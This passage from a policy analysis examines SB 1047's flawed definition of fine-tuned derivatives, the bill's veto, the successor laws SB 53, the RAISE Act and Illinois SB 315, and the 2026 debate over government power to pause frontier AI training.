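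Cheaper computing would also have made publishers responsible for more fine-tuning by others. At the lowest price in the table, outsiders could have fine-tuned a published model with up to 10^26 operations, as much computation as the bill's main threshold for new models, without becoming developers. In June, staff had doubted that an original developer could keep a model safe through less than a third as much fine-tuning. The August change protected startups that used open models, but it could have made publishing those models riskier.

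### A mistake in the definition of a derivative

The August amendments also put the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative, where it makes little sense. In the California Legislature's final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if its fine-tuning used *no more* than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the two definitions gave this result:

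| Fine-tuning | $10 million or less | More than $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither | Derivative |
| Above 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither | New covered model |

The drafters probably copied the cost condition from one definition to the other. To include everything below the new threshold, the derivative clause should have covered fine-tuning that used less than 3 × 10^25 operations *or* cost no more than $10 million.

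Read literally, the definition left out almost all fine-tuning. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, it included only jobs costing between $10 million and $30 million. At the example's price of $25 million per 10^26 operations, it included none, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost $7.5 million, which was below the $10 million minimum. The company that spent $8.75 million and a hobbyist who spent $500 removing a model's safeguards would each have made a model that was neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

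Another, smaller mistake was that the yearly inflation adjustment applied to the $10 million in the definition of a covered model but not to the $10 million in the definition of a derivative, so the two amounts would have diverged.

Published explanations of the bill mostly gave the rule its drafters seem to have intended. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. Mowshowitz's guide says fine-tunes costing less than $10 million "are the responsibility of the original developer". Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, included the cost condition but described fine-tuned derivatives as needing *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill treated those models as new covered models, so even a specialist reader had trouble with the clause.

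### Did original developers still answer for cheap fine-tuning?

The bill probably would have made original developers responsible for cheap fine-tuning by others, despite its literal wording. Courts can depart from a statute's literal words when following them would produce an absurd result. Read literally, the bill would have made an original developer responsible for a stranger's $20 million of fine-tuning but not for $500 of it, although cheap fine-tuning is far more common and far easier for a criminal to afford. Nothing in the supporters' explanations suggests that anyone wanted this.

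A court might not have needed to correct the definition, because other clauses had much the same effect as a correction. The release ban also applied to the original model and covered harms that it materially enabled. If a few dollars of fine-tuning can turn a published model into a guide to making a pathogen, the published model has arguably enabled any harm the altered copy causes. The developer's protocol also had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, with no minimum amount of either. A developer that tested only the unaltered model would have broken this rule whatever "derivative" meant.

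The mistake could have mattered more for copies on the original developer's servers, where some companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. The developer's duties on cybersecurity, shutdown and incident reporting extended to derivatives it controlled, but under the bill's literal wording, a customer's cheaply altered copy was not a derivative. If thieves stole only that copy, the developer could have argued that it did not have to report the theft within 72 hours. The state could have replied that the thieves had in effect taken the covered model, since light fine-tuning leaves most of what the model learned in place.

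The release ban's broad wording may also have left the original developer with some responsibility for fine-tuning above the threshold. The privacy committee's staff wrote in June that responsibility "switches over" to the fine-tuner, and Mowshowitz agrees in his guide. The final text made the fine-tuner a developer, but no clause released the original developer from the ban on publishing a dangerous model. If someone had spent $15 million turning a published model into a weapon, the state could still have argued that the original model materially enabled the attack. That case would have been harder to win than one about a $500 alteration, because few attackers have $15 million to spend on fine-tuning, and a court might have found the risk too small to make the original release unreasonable.

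## The vote, the veto and the laws that followed

The August 2024 amendments brought Anthropic close to supporting SB 1047, but the other large developers that had criticised the bill still opposed it. When Newsom vetoed it, he objected to its overall design and did not mention perjury, the Attorney General's lawsuits, the standard of care or fine-tuning. California and New York have since passed less demanding laws. In November 2026, however, Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving the government power to stop risky training, which no version of SB 1047 would have done.

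### Reactions to the final text

In its letter of 21 August, Anthropic gave Newsom several reasons to sign the bill, though it never asked him to. The company thought it could manage the work the bill required, and the amendments had greatly reduced its fear that the bill would hinder innovation. It expected serious misuse of AI in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. It also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, because they had realised only "very late" how important it was to avoid unnecessary burdens.

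ThePrint reported in August that OpenAI believed the federal government should regulate AI and that the California bill created an uncertain legal environment. Google and Meta had also sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill could make the state unfavourable to AI development. On 22 August, the day of the last floor amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill's requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts, and urged him to veto the bill if it passed.

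The amendments gave these opponents less reason to change their minds than they gave Anthropic. Anthropic had objected mainly to how California would enforce the duties, which legislators could change. But they could not amend the bill to satisfy a company that wanted Congress to regulate AI instead. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024), published on the day of the veto, still listed OpenAI among the bill's opponents.

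Elon Musk supported the bill on X on 26 August, describing the decision as a tough call. The bill could have applied to his own AI company, xAI. He had called for AI regulation for many years and did not attribute his support to the amendments.

Democrats on the US House Science Committee had already acknowledged the August changes but still opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, criticised it as a threat to innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

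### The votes of 28 and 29 August

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's wording 30–9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. JURIST gives the Assembly vote as 49–15.

In May, the Senate had passed a stricter version 32–1. The bill drew eight more votes against it in August. The amendments did not necessarily cost it support, since the campaign against it had grown over the summer, but the bill clearly remained controversial despite the concessions.

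Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had passed the Senate with more than enough votes to meet that threshold, but its Assembly vote was six short. The Legislature, which had not overridden a governor since 1979, did not override this veto.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that there must be "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He disagreed with OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber on this point, although he vetoed the bill as they wanted.

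Governor Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". No amendment had addressed this objection, and the 5 June changes had strengthened it by replacing the performance test with the $100 million minimum.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. In all twelve texts, developers' duties did depend on the model rather than on how people used it.

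Ignoring a model's intended use would be a serious fault in many AI laws, because a model that helps decide who gets a loan can do damage that a model for writing party invitations cannot. But SB 1047 was about weapons, cyberattacks and similar disasters, and a company's intended use for a model is a poor guide to those risks. A person can use the same general-purpose assistant to write invitations and to ask about pathogens, and a thief who steals the weights can ignore the intended use altogether.

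The first objection suggested that the bill should cover more models, while the second suggested that it should demand less of some models it already covered. A law could do both by regulating particular uses, but it would then need another way to deal with dangerous abilities in general-purpose models.

The amendments had partly met Newsom's demand for a framework that could keep pace with the technology, since the Government Operations Agency would have revised the computing thresholds and safety guidance every year. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned the Board of Frontier Models but not these yearly revisions.

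Newsom's remaining complaint was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to work by the US AI Safety Institute and to his administration's studies of threats to infrastructure. The bill required developers to consider federal guidance, but no amendment added such an analysis.

Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes much of the final text, but it understates the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A year later, Newsom signed a law built around those three requirements.

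### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the regulation of frontier AI. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, and Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act was the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. It took effect in January 2026.

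SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It has no minimum training cost, but most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models applies to SB 53 as well, because a small company with a dangerous model trained below the threshold has no duties under either bill.

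Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law defines these as risks of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. They must also publish reports on new frontier models and send summaries to the state about the risks of using models internally.

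### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was softened in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

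The New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the original article, including its ban on risky releases, and replaced it with one modelled largely on SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

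New York gave an administrative office more power than California had. The final law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the delay as extra time for developers to prepare.

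### What became of the four clauses

| Question | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers swear to their filings? | No, but a senior officer had to sign | No | No oath for safety frameworks or incident reports |
| Do penalties require harm? | Yes, or an imminent risk | No; up to $1 million per violation | No; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
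| Is there a duty of care or a ban on risky release? | Both | Neither | Neither |
| When does fine-tuning make a company a developer? | At 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Probably only if the company itself uses more than 10^26 operations | Follows SB 53's approach |

The perjury clause never returned, but SB 53 does more about dishonesty than SB 1047's final text did. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about a large developer's compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If an executive knowingly published a false account of a safety test, the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the state would have had to rely mostly on other laws to punish the same conduct.

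SB 53 also dropped the harm condition for penalties, although the penalties are much smaller. If a company with a $200 million model never published a safety plan and the model hurt no one, SB 1047 would have allowed an injunction but no penalty. In the same case, SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million. It does not expressly provide for an injunction against the developer, though the Attorney General might be able to get one under California's unfair competition law.

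If the same company carelessly released a dangerous model and people died, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation, plus damages. SB 53 does not make the careless release itself a violation. The state could penalise the company for breaking its own framework or misleading the public, but if the company honestly followed a weak framework, it might owe nothing under SB 53. Injured people could still sue for negligence.

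Both laws keep the August 2024 standard of reasonable care only as an aspiration, in their legislative findings. The findings state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Findings explain why legislators passed a law and can help courts interpret it, but they do not create a duty that the Attorney General can enforce.

SB 53 also makes fine-tuning less likely to turn a company into a developer. The law adds the original training and later fine-tuning together when deciding whether a model is above the threshold, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. A startup that fine-tunes a downloaded model with 5 × 10^25 operations probably does not qualify. SB 1047 would have made it a developer if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

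All this is close to the plan for enforcement before harm that Anthropic proposed in July 2024. SB 53 left out the other half of that plan, a specific rule on liability after a catastrophe, and relies on ordinary negligence law instead.

Illinois has revived another part of SB 1047, the requirement for independent audits. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is similar to the California and New York laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, as they would have under the July 2024 text of SB 1047. They matter because a law that penalises companies for breaking their own promises works only if someone can find out when those promises are broken.

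### Should government be able to stop training?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, again discussed acting before harm occurs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and a way to pace the development of the most capable models.

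The second and fifth elements go furthest beyond SB 1047. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run. An agency would set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without corresponding safety and security measures. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) called this close to a "license to train" because the agency could act without showing an imminent risk.

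The early texts of SB 1047 had also prohibited some training, but they left the developer to judge the risk first, and the final text dropped the ban. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could intervene while the model was still inside the company. This would cover dangers that a ban on release would not, such as theft of the weights or a model that escapes its developer's control.

Anthropic distrusted a new state agency's judgement in 2024, but it also told Newsom that detailed rules might become appropriate in two or three years, so Amodei's proposal is less of a reversal than it appears. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he still opposes a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

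It is still hard to judge a model before it exists. An agency that wants to block a training run must rely on forecasts, tests of earlier models or tests of a partly trained one. It may stop a harmless model if it acts on a forecast, but if it waits for clear evidence, the dangerous model may already be on the company's servers. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, which would help a company challenge a bad decision but would not make the forecasts more accurate.

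David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Opponents of SB 1047 had made a similar complaint.

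The point about small models depends on whom the law covers. According to Parekh, Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most businesses that customise a model would fall outside it. But safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and alter. If legislators covered those too, they would again have to decide how much fine-tuning makes a company responsible. The claim about large labs is harder to dismiss, because even a company close to the frontier may struggle to pay for outside evaluators and repeated testing.

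In September, Sacks had argued that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wants both. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. SB 1047 had combined regulation and liability in the same way.

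Mowshowitz agreed that liability alone was not enough, but criticised Amodei for asserting, without much argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". On that view, a power to block training is useful only if the agency demands more than the best companies already do.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, another critic, Karpf (2026), responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject. He agreed that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. His argument is against letting companies set the pace of AI development, and it could support a public agency with real power, provided the companies did not write its standards.

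The leading developers disagree on who should enforce a slowdown. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before going further. Parekh noted that they gave government no role in enforcing those limits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

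By early December 2026, none of this had become federal law. The main developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen pointed out that it had no real enforcement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, which would still need the president's signature. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can adopt stricter rules.
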